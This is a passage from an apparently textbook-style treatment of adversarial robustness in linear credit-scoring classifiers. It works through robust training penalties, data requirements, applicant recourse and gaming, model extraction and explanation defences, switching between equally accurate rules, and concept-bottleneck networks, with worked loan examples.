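The lender can adapt the training objective to a more realistic attacker and keep it convex. If each feature has its own limit εᵢ, the lender subtracts the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ| from each margin. For the dishonest applicant described by the fraud team, that sum is 1.6, the most the applicant could lower the score. If only people who expect a refusal have a reason to cheat, the lender subtracts the sum only from the margins of class 1.

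### Robust training and ordinary penalties

The lasso also discourages large weights by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. Robust training against L∞ attacks uses the same norm but subtracts it from each margin before calculating the loss.

This makes the penalty depend on how well the model fits each case. With the logistic loss, a small increase in the dual norm raises the loss by 0.05ε per unit for a case whose lowered margin is 3, 0.5ε for one at zero, and 0.88ε for one at −2. The lasso adds λ per unit regardless of the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the robust penalty can therefore start to disappear once the model predicts most cases confidently. But if the model already fits the data badly, the penalty remains and makes the fit worse.

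They also compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 per pixel worked well, but an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left more than 5 per cent of the training digits misclassified. They attribute this to the penalty overestimating the damage an attacker can do to a network with several layers.

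For support vector machines (SVMs), an ordinary norm penalty is a form of robust training. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who can disturb the training cases by a total of c. If no straight boundary separates the classes, every linear classifier leaves at least one case on the wrong side. The adversary can apply the whole disturbance to that case and raise its hinge loss by c‖w‖\*. Dividing the disturbance among several cases does no more damage, because the hinge loss rises by at most one unit per unit of lost margin. The worst total loss is therefore the ordinary total plus c‖w‖\*, and minimising it is the same as fitting an SVM with a norm penalty.

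That result explains why penalised classifiers tend to be more robust, but it does not guarantee a known amount of protection for each decision. Suppose a lender has 10,000 training loans and the adversary has a shared budget of c = 1. The adversary can move one loan by 1, or all of them by 0.0001. Real applicants don't share a budget, and if each of them can move by 0.2, the total is 2,000. Xu and colleagues prefer the shared budget because separate budgets assume that every case suffers its worst disturbance at once, which is too pessimistic for random noise. That assumption is fair for people who are all trying to get past the same rule. The equivalence also fails when a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the penalty is then only an upper limit on the damage.

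The correspondence with ridge and lasso is looser. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) study models that predict an amount instead of a class. They prove that if the features average zero, the amounts are positive and the weights are small enough, training against L∞ attacks gives a lasso solution and training against L2 attacks gives a ridge solution. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten features per patient, the lasso weights and the L∞-trained weights were almost indistinguishable as the penalty and the attack budget varied.

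Too large a budget in adversarial training can drive every weight to zero. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, found that this happened on the diabetes data at a budget of about 0.3 with L2 training, whereas ridge weights shrank gradually as the penalty grew. The 2023 paper gives the exact threshold for regression. For logistic regression with two equally common classes, the same calculation gives a threshold of half the distance between the class averages, measured in the attacker's norm. At that budget the attacker can move both averages to their midpoint, and the model can do no better than ignore every feature.

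### The two-feature example under attack

The two-feature example, where linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8, shows how much accuracy is given up for robustness. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by 0.2. Against a class 1 case, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second, which reduces the score by 0.2 × (1 + 0.8) = 0.36, on a scale where the first weight is 1. Under attack, each class average is 0.14 from the boundary instead of 0.5. The noise in the score still has a standard deviation of 0.6, so accuracy drops from 79.8 to 59.2 per cent. For the rule that uses only the first feature, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and accuracy drops from 69.1 to 61.8 per cent. This rule is therefore more accurate than LDA under this attack, although it is less accurate without one. The two rules are equally accurate, at 63.1 per cent, when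 the attacker can change each feature by 1/6.

To find the most robust rule, the lender can apply LDA to the class averages as they stand after the attack. The attack moves them from (1, 0) and (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2), so the gap between them changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4). The weights become

(1/0.36) × (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4, 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) = (0.78, −0.22)

The second weight is now −0.29 times the first instead of −0.8. This rule is right 62.1 per cent of the time under attack and 73.7 per cent of the time otherwise.

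| Budget per feature | LDA, attacked | First feature only, attacked | Most robust rule, attacked | Most robust rule, unattacked | Its second weight relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 79.8% | 79.8% | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 70.3% | 65.5% | 70.6% | 79.4% | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 59.2% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 73.7% | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 47.3% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 69.1% | 0 |

(These rules maximise accuracy under attack. Minimising a robust logistic or hinge loss would give somewhat different weights.)

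With an attack budget of 0.2, robust training lowers clean accuracy by 6.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.9 points. The attack still does most of its damage because the classes overlap so much that no linear rule can resist one of that size. From a budget of about 0.22 upwards, the best rule ignores the second feature, a suppressor, because an attacker can do more harm through it than it does good. This also makes the weights easier to interpret, because the misleading negative weight is gone.

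### Sparse weights or even weights

The right penalty depends on the norm that limits the attacker's changes. If the attacker can make small changes to every feature, the right penalty is L1, which tends to produce sparse weights, many of them zero. For an attacker who can make large changes to a few features, the penalty should use the dual norm, L∞, which is the size of the largest weight. Penalising it spreads the weights evenly.

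An example with three uncorrelated features shows both effects. Within each class, each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages for the three features lie 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 from the midpoint between the classes.

| Attacker's limit | Weight on the first | Weight on the second | Weight on the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 on every feature (L∞) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
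| 0.6 in total (L1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The L∞ budget shrinks every weight by the same amount and removes any feature whose weight is smaller than that amount. The L1 budget caps the largest weights at a common value and leaves the smaller ones unchanged. An L2 budget would shrink every weight by the same factor, which would not change any decisions.

The ceiling raises accuracy against the L1 attack only modestly, from 72.2 to 74.0 per cent, and lowers accuracy on unaltered cases by 1.3 points. Sometimes retraining gains nothing. In the two-feature example, an attacker limited to a total change of 0.2 would apply it all to the first feature, which has the larger weight. The original LDA rule is then still the best one, with an accuracy of 69.1 per cent under attack.

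Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, compared SVMs with five different penalties on spam and on malicious PDF files. They ran each experiment five times, with 500 legitimate and 500 malicious items split equally between training and testing. Their attacker knew the weights and changed as few words or keywords as possible. As the theory predicts, the SVM with the L∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. In an earlier experiment on PDF files, strengthening the standard L2 penalty hardly helped, which suggests that the choice of norm matters more than the strength of the penalty.

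They also attacked a picture of a handwritten 9. The classifier trained with the L∞ penalty was more robust when the attacker changed a few pixels a lot, and the one trained with the standard L2 penalty was more robust when the attacker changed many pixels a little. This result also fits the theory, but it comes from a single image.

### What this means for short scorecards

Short scorecards are sparse by design, so they hold up well against an attacker who can shift every entry slightly but badly against one who can falsify a single entry. If a lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more, an applicant with 6 points has to lose 3 to be accepted. That takes three false answers when no entry is worth more than 1 point, but only one when a self-reported entry is worth 3.

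The loan example shows the conflict between defending against the two kinds of attacker. The absolute values of its weights add up to 3.0. Suppose the lender spreads that total evenly, giving each feature a weight of 0.75 with its original sign. The refused applicant's score is then 0.81. An applicant who falsifies one feature must now change it by 1.08 to reverse the refusal, up from 0.75 under the original rule. But one who falsifies all four features must change each by only 0.27, down from 0.30. The even rule may also be less accurate, since the original weights came from the data.

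*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, describes the conflict as a trade-off between security and sparsity. A sparse rule is compact, but an attacker can evade it by changing a few features. A secure rule relies on many features, some redundant, and takes longer to read. The study's secure SVM keeps the ordinary SVM objective and adds an upper and a lower limit on every weight. As the limits tighten, more weights reach one of them, as they would under an L∞ penalty.

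Setting different limits for different features can keep a scorecard short, because a lender needs to cap only the weights on entries that applicants can falsify. Late payments come from the credit bureau, so their weight can stay at 1.2 or even rise, while the lender caps the weight on self-reported years of employment. With an integer scorecard, the lender can do the same by allowing up to 5 points for verified entries and 1 point for the rest. An applicant would then still have to falsify several entries to change the decision, even though the scorecard has few features. This works only if the verified entries predict default well enough to account for most of the score.

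Demontis and colleagues offer a compromise for cases where every feature is open to attack. Their "octagonal" penalty is

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

with ρ between 0 and 1. A low ρ favours few features and a high ρ favours even weights. In their experiments, the octagonal SVM was reasonably secure with much sparser weights than the L∞ version.

Demontis and colleagues measure evenness by dividing the L1 norm of the weights by the number of features times the largest weight. This gives 1 for perfectly even weights and 0.625 for the loan rule. An auditor should not rely on this number alone, because on the PDF files the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. Demontis and colleagues explain that their attacker could only add keywords, while the measure assumes that features can move in either direction. For such an attacker, a better check is the size of the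 most helpful weight among the features the attacker can change.

### How much data robustness needs

Training a robust classifier can take more data than training an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two normally distributed classes with d independent features. Here, a linear classifier can reach an error rate of at most 1 per cent with a single training case. To reach the same error rate under an L∞ attack of size ε, it needs a number of cases proportional to ε²√d, except when ε is very small. With 100 times as many features, it needs about ten times as many cases. The paper also proves that no other method, linear or not, can do much better.

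An example shows where the extra demand comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with a standard deviation of 3. The ideal rule weights every feature equally. A rule learned from one class 1 case could use that case's feature values as its weights, so each weight would be 1 plus a large random error. On new cases the errors mostly cancel, and the rule is almost always right.

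The errors in the weights don't cancel under attack, because the attacker pushes each feature in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. The absolute weights average 2.5 instead of 1, so a change of 0.40 per feature is enough to reverse a typical decision, compared with 1.0 for the ideal rule. An attack of 0.5 per feature reverses nearly every decision. Averaging nine training cases cuts the errors to a third and raises the change needed to 0.86, so the averaged rule withstands the same attack almost every time. Both rules are equally accurate on unaltered cases, so testing on those cases would not reveal that the first rule needs more data.

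Schmidt and colleagues prove that when the features are yes/no answers, linear classifiers still need much more data to be robust against small changes, but a slightly non-linear rule does not. That rule first rounds each feature to the nearest permitted value, which removes any change too small to turn a yes into a no. A lender that converts ages and debt ratios into bands already gets some of this protection, except near the edge of a band, where a small lie moves the applicant into the next one.

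Adversarial training can also lower robust accuracy when data is scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) tested it on the Waterbirds image dataset, with an attack that changed the illumination. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than 200 training images and helped with more. To explain this, the study separated the errors caused by the attack from those the classifier would have made anyway. With 20 training images, allowing larger perturbations during training slightly reduced the errors caused by the attack but increased the other errors by much more.

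*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy when there was little data, particularly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there was plenty. These figures are for unaltered images, so they don't contradict the Waterbirds result, which seems to show the opposite but concerns attacked images. Both results come from image experiments, so the figure of 200 is little guide to how many loans a lender needs. A lender therefore can't assume that adversarial training will change accuracy in the expected direction, and has to measure accuracy on both unaltered and attacked held-out cases.

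### Fitting the weights

The robust objective is convex, so its best value is well defined, but gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, can be very slow to find it. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses this method for logistic regression under L∞ attacks, assuming that a straight boundary still separates the classes after every allowed change to the inputs. The weights then grow without limit, as in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, so only their direction matters. Earlier work had shown that this direction approaches the one with the widest margin after the attack, provided the steps were extremely small. Feng and Paudice prove this for steps of any constant size.

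Convergence can be extremely slow. After t steps, the remaining error in the direction is at most proportional to ln(ln t)/ln t, and it is that large in an example with two training cases. The expression equals 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

They also prove that no step size works quickly on every dataset. For any number of steps T above a modest minimum, they construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed level after T steps, whatever the step size. The dataset contains one example, with one strong feature and a vast number of weak ones, each smaller than the attacker's budget. The best classifier gives the weak features zero weight. But the L1 term pushes each weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so every step overshoots and the weights keep swinging back and forth across zero. Each swing is tiny, but together they outweigh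 the progress on the strong feature. The loss also keeps rising occasionally however long training runs, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

Few lenders will meet this worst case, since 100 steps require 1.6 billion weak features. An analyst can't tell from the number of steps whether training has finished, and shouldn't treat an occasional rise in the loss as a bug.

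Ribeiro and colleagues report a method for linear models that converges faster than gradient descent on the original objective. It replaces the penalty in the loss with a separate variable that must be at least as large as the penalty, which makes the loss smooth. After each step, the method shrinks the weights to restore this condition. For L∞ attacks, it sets small weights to exactly zero, which prevents the swinging. A general-purpose convex solver is enough for a rule with four features, but it may not be for genetic data. On a regression problem with the whole genomes of 504 lines of wheat, a general solver had not finished after a day, while a method that Ribeiro and colleagues designed for regression took less than five minutes.

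Adversarial training also has uses unrelated to attackers. In the wheat study, Ribeiro and colleagues used a default budget, worked out from the data, instead of tuning a lasso. The resulting model explained 35 per cent of the variation in the trait and the tuned lasso explained 38 per cent, with widely overlapping intervals. According to the theory in the 2023 paper, such a budget should shrink as the dataset grows. An attacker's budget doesn't shrink with more data, so a lender should not use the software's default to estimate what applicants can falsify.

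### Choosing the budget and judging the cost

The lender should set the budget from the written description of the attacker, in real units such as dollars or months, before looking at accuracy figures. Two limits help check the budget. The lower limit, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is the precision of the data. An 8-bit image can't record differences smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier shouldn't react to them. Similarly, a loan form that asks for whole years of employment can be off by half a year even when the applicant is honest. The upper limit is half the gap between the class averages, at which point training returns a rule that ignores every feature. In the two-feature example, this is 0.5. If the realistic budget is near the upper limit, training can't solve the problem.

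The lender then fits the classifier with several training budgets, starting from zero, and tests each version against the same realistic attack. The best training budget can differ from the attacker's, as Ribeiro and colleagues found in some of their regression experiments. The results below are for the two-feature example, with an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an attack of 0.2 |
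|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.1 | 79.4% | 60.5% |
| 0.2 | 73.7% | 62.1% |

Training at half the attacker's budget improves performance under attack by 1.3 points and reduces performance without an attack by only 0.4 points. Moving from half to the full budget adds another 1.6 points under attack but takes away a further 5.7 points without one.

Whether such a price is worth paying depends on the share of attacked cases, as it did in the choice between XGBoost and logistic regression. If robust training loses L points of clean accuracy and gains G points under attack, it makes fewer errors overall when the share of attacked cases exceeds

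L / (L + G)

Training with a budget of 0.1 beats the ordinary rule only when attackers submit more than about 24 per cent of the cases. Training at 0.2 beats training at 0.1 only when they submit more than about 78 per cent. A lender that suspects 5 per cent of its applicants of lying should therefore keep the ordinary rule.

If accepting a dishonest applicant costs the lender five times as much as a mistake about an honest one, the lender multiplies G by five, and the first threshold falls from 24 to about 6 per cent. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* uses a similar weighting in tuning, choosing the settings that maximise clean accuracy plus λ times the accuracy under simulated attack, averaged over attacks of increasing size. If a share s of cases come from attackers and all errors count equally, the matching value of λ is s/(1 − s), or 0.11 for a share of 10 per cent.

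These calculations depend on reliable figures for L and G, so the lender should compare the versions as carefully as it would compare a complex model with its baseline. If accuracy under attack doesn't clearly improve, the training set may be too small, and the ordinary rule is the safer choice. The lender should also decide in advance how much clean accuracy it is willing to lose, because honest applicants are the ones affected. At a training budget of 0.2, about 6 more in every 100 of them would get the wrong decision.

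Before accepting any loss, the lender should work out what it would gain by checking the records instead. In the two-feature example, if the lender verifies the second feature, the attacker can change only the first, and the original LDA rule is 69.1 per cent accurate under attack. If the lender verifies the first feature instead, accuracy under attack is 71.5 per cent. Both are far better than the 62.1 per cent that robust training achieves, and accuracy on honest cases stays at 79.8 per cent. Checking costs money for every application, but the lender can use the weights to choose which entry to check. The best choice is the entry with the largest product of its absolute weight and the amount by which an applicant could falsify it.

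## Disclosing the model to the people it judges

Finding the easiest permitted changes that bring the score down to zero can help a refused applicant qualify, but it can also help a cheat decide what to fake. The lender therefore has to decide how much of the rule to reveal, and to whom. Adversarial training makes faking harder whatever the lender reveals, but it also leads to more wrong decisions about honest applicants.

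### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, use the word recourse for a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within their power. Paying off a debt counts and becoming younger doesn't. For a linear classifier, they look for the change a that solves this problem:

minimise cost(a), where a is a permitted change and x + a gets the favourable decision

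The lender's fraud team solved the same problem for a dishonest applicant, with different permitted changes and a different measure of how hard each one is to make. Ustun and colleagues limit each feature to realistic values, which excludes impossible changes such as holding half a credit card or giving up a doctorate. They then pass the problem to an integer-programming solver, which took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. Repeating the search while excluding the combinations of features already found gives a list of different ways to get approved, which they call a flipset. If the solver finds that no permitted change works, this proves that the person has no recourse.

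A rule can be easy to read and still leave people without recourse. Suppose a scorecard approves anyone with 3 points, gives 1 point for each of three things an applicant can change, and deducts 2 points for ever having defaulted. Someone who once defaulted can get at most 1 point, so no change they make will get them approved.

Ustun and colleagues found this problem in logistic regressions fitted to 30,000 credit card records with nine strengths of an absolute-value penalty. The strength hardly affected the test error, but strong penalties left some people without recourse by removing features that people could change. Everyone had recourse under weak penalties. The median person with recourse had to move at least one feature by 20 percentiles under a weak penalty and by 39 under a strong one. The people without recourse were all denied it by a feature that recorded whether they had ever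 defaulted. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would give them recourse.

The training data also affects how much applicants must change to be approved. In a second experiment, a model was trained without anyone under 35 and then applied to the whole population. The median change that young adults needed rose from 14 to 66 percentiles, although both models approved the same share of applicants.

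### Improving the outcome or only the score

Some changes on these lists would not make anyone a better borrower. On a German credit dataset, one applicant's options included getting a telephone. In the second experiment, a list for a 28-year-old included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. A misleading sign on the coefficient of one of several correlated features would explain that advice.

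*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes two responses to a classifier: improvement, which makes the true outcome better, and gaming, which changes only the prediction. Early work concentrated on gaming. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), Hardt and colleagues assumed that people alter their features without altering their true class, and Kleinberg and Raghavan later studied people who can improve.

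The distinction depends on causes, which the weights don't show. Suppose the refused loan applicant's true risk is 71 per cent, as the lender estimates. Suppose also that lowering the debt ratio by one standard deviation reduces the log-odds of default by 0.6, not the 0.8 implied by the weight, and that staying longer in a job has no effect on repayment.

| What the applicant does | Lender's score | True risk of default |
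|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 71% |
| Pays off debt, lowering the ratio by 1.125 | 0 | 56% |
| Hides the same amount of debt | 0 | 71% |
| Stays in the job, raising years employed by 1.5 | 0 | 71% |

Under this definition, the applicant who stays in the job games the rule without lying. The applicant who pays off debt does improve, but gets the loan at a risk of 56 per cent, above the lender's intended limit of 50. Lowering the true risk to 50 per cent would take a reduction of 1.5.

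*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) assumes that people who reach new feature values have the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had those values. This removes the need to sort features into causes and non-causes, and which changes count as manipulation then depends on the deployed classifier. Under this assumption, paying off the debt and staying in the job would both bring the risk down to 50 per cent. The assumption fails for a feature that predicts repayment without affecting it.

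People's choices also depend on how hard each option is. In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people improve if improving is easy enough, and if it is very hard, everyone who acts chooses manipulation. Moving the cut-off changes who acts, but not which of these patterns holds. A lender that only becomes stricter should therefore not expect applicants who manipulate to start paying off their debts instead.

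Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring the temptation to cheat by comparing the cheapest way to reverse a decision using only features that really affect repayment with the cheapest way when easily manipulated features are also allowed. If paying down debt costs $3,000 per standard deviation, the honest route costs the loan applicant $3,375. The cheapest dishonest route in the fraud team's table costs $150. But if the lender verifies debt and employment, a cheat can lower the score by only 0.2, by manipulating recent applications, which is too little to reverse the refusal. The lender can then tell applicants about the debt ratio with little risk.

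A list of changes can also hurt the person who receives it if it leads to a loan they can't repay. Ustun and colleagues propose listing only changes that are likely to improve repayment as well as the score. That requires evidence about what causes people to repay, which a lender has to collect separately.

### Why secrecy protects little

A lender might hope to prevent gaming by hiding the weights. But if it reports exact probabilities, each one reveals a score, because the score is ln(p/(1 − p)). The refused applicant's 71 per cent gives the equation

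0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 0.5w₃ + 0.25w₄ + b = 0.9

which has five unknowns, the four weights and the intercept. Four more applicants supply the other equations, provided that none of the five follows from the rest. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, show that for a logistic regression with d features, d + 1 random inputs are very likely to be enough. The applicants could simply compare letters. Ustun and colleagues mention an effort in Germany to reverse-engineer the Schufa credit score by crowdsourcing.

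Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages hardly protects the weights. The five queries described in the first section still recover each weight to within 0.05 of its true value.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained themselves in place of a victim's. They copied one logistic regression with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

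Withholding the probabilities slows the attacker down. Lowd and Meek's approach needs only yes/no decisions, and about 40 test applications are enough to work out the relative weights of the loan rule. For more complex models, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without the probabilities, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99 per cent of inputs.

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that equation-solving attacks need one to four queries per parameter and that the attacker must know the type of model. For a credit scorecard, the type is easy to guess. Queries are harder to make, because each one is a loan application with a name on it. Limiting repeat applications probably protects the rule better than hiding the formula.

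A lender can undo even that protection by explaining a refusal. Suppose it sends the applicant a letter listing how far each feature, changed by itself, would have to move to get the loan approved. The 40 test applications would have measured these same distances, so the applicant can calculate the relative weights from the letter alone. They can then use their own record to calculate the intercept on the same scale. This is enough to predict every decision the rule would make, but not the probabilities.

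An attacker may not need the weights at all, because a change that fools one linear classifier often fools others. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, study training sets that a straight boundary can separate. They prove that one direction of change works against every linear classifier that gets all the training cases right. It comes from the classifier with the widest margin, whose weights v are a sum over the training cases:

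v = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

where no αᵢ is negative and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. For any other accurate classifier, with weights w and intercept b,

w·v = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)

because the terms with b cancel. Each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the margin of a case that the classifier gets right, so it is positive, and so is w·v. Moving a class 1 case in the direction −v therefore lowers its score under every accurate classifier, and moving it far enough flips the decision. The theorem doesn't promise that the distance is small.

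Charles and colleagues extend the result to two classifiers trained on separate samples from the same population. With high probability, one direction works against both for many of the training cases, but the guarantee is weak for small samples. It covers at least 58 per cent of each sample of 10,000 cases, but only 15 per cent of each sample of 1,000, if 10 per cent of cases have margins below 1 and the greatest lengths of the weights and of an input multiply to 5.

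The shortest attack on one classifier may not work on another. Suppose class 1 cases lie near (2, 2) and class 0 cases near (−2, −2). One rule classifies by the sign of the first feature and another by the sign of the second, and both are accurate. For a case at (2, 2), lowering the first feature by slightly more than 2 changes the first rule's output but not the second's. An attacker has to lower both features to change both outputs.

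### What lenders have to tell applicants

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants a notice that explains "the principal reason for the denial", as Ustun and colleagues describe it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) quotes a 2022 statement by the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that every refused applicant has a right to a specific explanation, even if the lender uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. The paper also cites the 2016 European data protection regulation as requiring explanations for high-stakes decisions.

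Neither paper describes a duty to publish the weights. Zhong and colleagues say that the laws require explanations but not recourse. They interpret the laws as requiring an explanation to be completely faithful to the model, but that requirement doesn't determine which reason is the principal one. In the loan example, the principal reason is either late payments or debt ratio, depending on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

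These accounts date from 2018 to 2025, and neither covers the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for high-risk systems. A lender has to check the current text of the American rules and of the Act before deciding what to send.

### Giving reasons without the rule

Suppliers worry that anyone can copy a readable model, so Zhong, Chen and Rudin propose a way to give true reasons for a decision while revealing as little of the model as possible. Their method, Faithful Defense, applies to models made of if-then rules, which refuse an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. They note that additive scorecards with banded features can be converted to this form.

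Suppose one rule in a lender's model refuses anyone with an income below $5,000. If the lender gave only that rule as the explanation, an attacker would learn that the model refuses everyone with an income that low. The method therefore adds other conditions that are true of the applicant, up to a set number, and chooses them so that the explanation covers as few training cases as possible. The lender might tell a 19-year-old applicant "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under". This explanation is faithful in the sense that the model refuses everyone who fits it. If an earlier explanation already covers a new applicant, the lender reuses it so that the attacker learns nothing more.

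Zhong and colleagues tested this on three credit datasets, against attackers who could submit 2,000 applications, chosen in one of three ways, and train a copy on the replies. The padded explanations covered fewer refused cases than either the original rules or rules with randomly chosen extra conditions. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copy was also usually less accurate, and sometimes hardly better than a copy made without any explanations. The benefit was less clear on the smallest dataset, which had 480 cases.

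They also checked how often an explanation covered people whom the model would accept. Theirs never did, while the rate for the explanation tool LIME was between 3 and 20 per cent. They don't claim the defence is permanent, since an attacker with enough queries can copy the model even without explanations.

An auditor would object to the words "and age 20 or under" because the rule does not use age. The 19-year-old may conclude that the lender discriminates against young people, or wait two years and apply again with the same income. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split the rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else without changing any decision. The explanation would then quote a real rule. This is logically correct, but it defends the explanation by adding a useless feature to the model. They also count it as an advantage that their explanations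 hide which features the model uses, but an auditor needs to know that before anything else.

The objection is weaker if the auditor gets the full rule in confidence and only applicants get the shortened reasons. Even then, the lender should name only features that affect the score. For the loan rule, it can tell the refused applicant that it turns down everyone with a debt ratio of at least 0.4, late payments of at least 0.4, years employed of −0.3 or lower, and recent applications of at least 0.1. The lowest score in that group is 0.52, so the statement is true, and it reveals none of the weights. Adding unused features to the reasons would protect the rule better, but it would mislead applicants about what counted.

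### Switching between equally accurate rules

Another defence is to change the rule when someone learns to beat it. Hsu, Chen and colleagues study this for Rashomon sets, which are sets of almost equally accurate models, in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026). They find that a single sparse model reveals little about its training data but is easy to attack. They attacked decision trees one at a time on three datasets by flipping one yes/no feature per case, and the accuracy of every tree but one fell by at least 60 percentage points.

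Their result for linear classifiers is a theorem. Suppose an attacker with an L2 budget of η makes the most damaging change against a classifier with weights ŵ. Another classifier, with weights w, then loses

η‖w‖ × cos(angle between w and ŵ)

from every margin. At an angle of 60 degrees, it loses half as much as it would if the attacker had aimed at it directly, and at 90 degrees it loses nothing.

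The defence works only if the lender can find a rule that is nearly as accurate as the best one but at a clearly different angle from it. The lender can't do this in the two-feature example, because every rule within one percentage point of the best accuracy has a second weight between −0.62 and −0.98 times the first. These rules are all within 7 degrees of the best one, so switching to any of them removes less than 1 per cent of the attack's effect.

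Redundant features give the lender more choice among rules that score honest applicants identically. Suppose two credit bureaus supply late-payment figures that agree for every honest applicant. The lender can then put the weight of 1.2 on either figure, which gives two possible rules. An attacker who can tamper with any entry makes the shortest change that lowers the refused applicant's score from 0.9 to 0 under the first rule. The score under the second rule is still 0.5, so a lender using that rule refuses the applicant. But an attacker who knows both rules can defeat both with a single L2 change of 0.66, slightly more than the 0.56 needed to defeat one.

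Hsu and colleagues experimented mainly with decision trees. On six datasets, they attacked the best tree and tested the others on the altered cases. Trees whose predictions differed more from those of the best tree generally did better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the datasets. Attacks on several trees at once were less effective against each tree, and the search was so slow that the researchers stopped at ten trees. Linear classifiers aren't protected by a slow search, because finding the smallest change that defeats several of them is an easy convex problem.

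An appendix reports a few tests on neural networks. Ten image classifiers had an average accuracy of 97 per cent on unchanged pictures. An attack on one classifier reduced its accuracy to 44 per cent on average and the accuracy of the other nine to 62 per cent, so switching to another classifier recovered about a third of the lost accuracy.

The same variety is a risk if the lender publishes the whole set. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 cases and used an existing attack to reconstruct the cases from as many as 200 trees. The attack recovered more from very different trees than from similar ones. It might recover much less from the models of a lender with thousands of records, since 100 cases is a very small training set. The researchers also prove that, for any type of model, the average of the released models must be within a certain distance of the true pattern of outcomes, and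 that this distance shrinks as the number of models grows. Knowing that pattern doesn't by itself reveal whether a particular person was in the data. The researchers suggest that organisations keep a varied set for their own use and publish only a few representative models.

Switching rules also conflicts with recourse, which Ustun and colleagues define for a fixed model. An applicant who spends a year paying off debt because of a lender's letter may be refused again under a different rule. A lender that wants to switch rules and still offer recourse could put an expiry date on each letter and, until that date, judge the returning applicant by the rule the letter was based on.

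## Linear classifiers inside neural systems

The loan rule works on facts that a clerk can look up. Pictures, recordings and free text don't come with such facts, so developers often use a neural network to compute features and then apply a linear classifier to them. An auditor can still list and check the classifier's weights, but these describe only the last step, so the auditor also has to ask where the features came from and how an attacker could change them.

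### Concepts with names

A network with a concept bottleneck first computes a few quantities that people have names for, and a linear layer then turns those quantities into a prediction. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied a network of this kind that predicts the emotions in a piece of music. The network takes a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is at each moment, and computes seven numbers: melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic stability, tonal stability, rhythmic complexity, dissonance, and how major or minor the music sounds. The linear layer uses these numbers to compute eight ratings, such as tension and sadness.

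To make the seven numbers match their names, the researchers trained the network on two tasks at once. One was to predict musicians' ratings of these qualities in 5,000 snippets, and the other was to predict emotion ratings for film soundtrack excerpts. Errors on the two tasks counted equally.

An auditor can read the linear layer's 56 weights, seven for each emotion. Suppose dissonance has a weight of 0.4 in predicting tension, and the network rates a piece's dissonance at 7 when musicians would rate it at 4. The error adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the predicted tension, and the auditor can subtract it by hand. Musicians rated all 360 soundtrack excerpts, so the auditor can also measure how accurate each of the network's seven ratings is.

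How the system gets from the sound to a dissonance score of 7 remains opaque. A score that agrees with musicians on average may also depend on something else, such as recording quality, and that influence then enters the linear layer labeled as dissonance. Any of the seven concepts could also be a suppressor variable, so the weights aren't necessarily facts about music, though the concept names make it easy to read them that way.

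### Measured properties of an image

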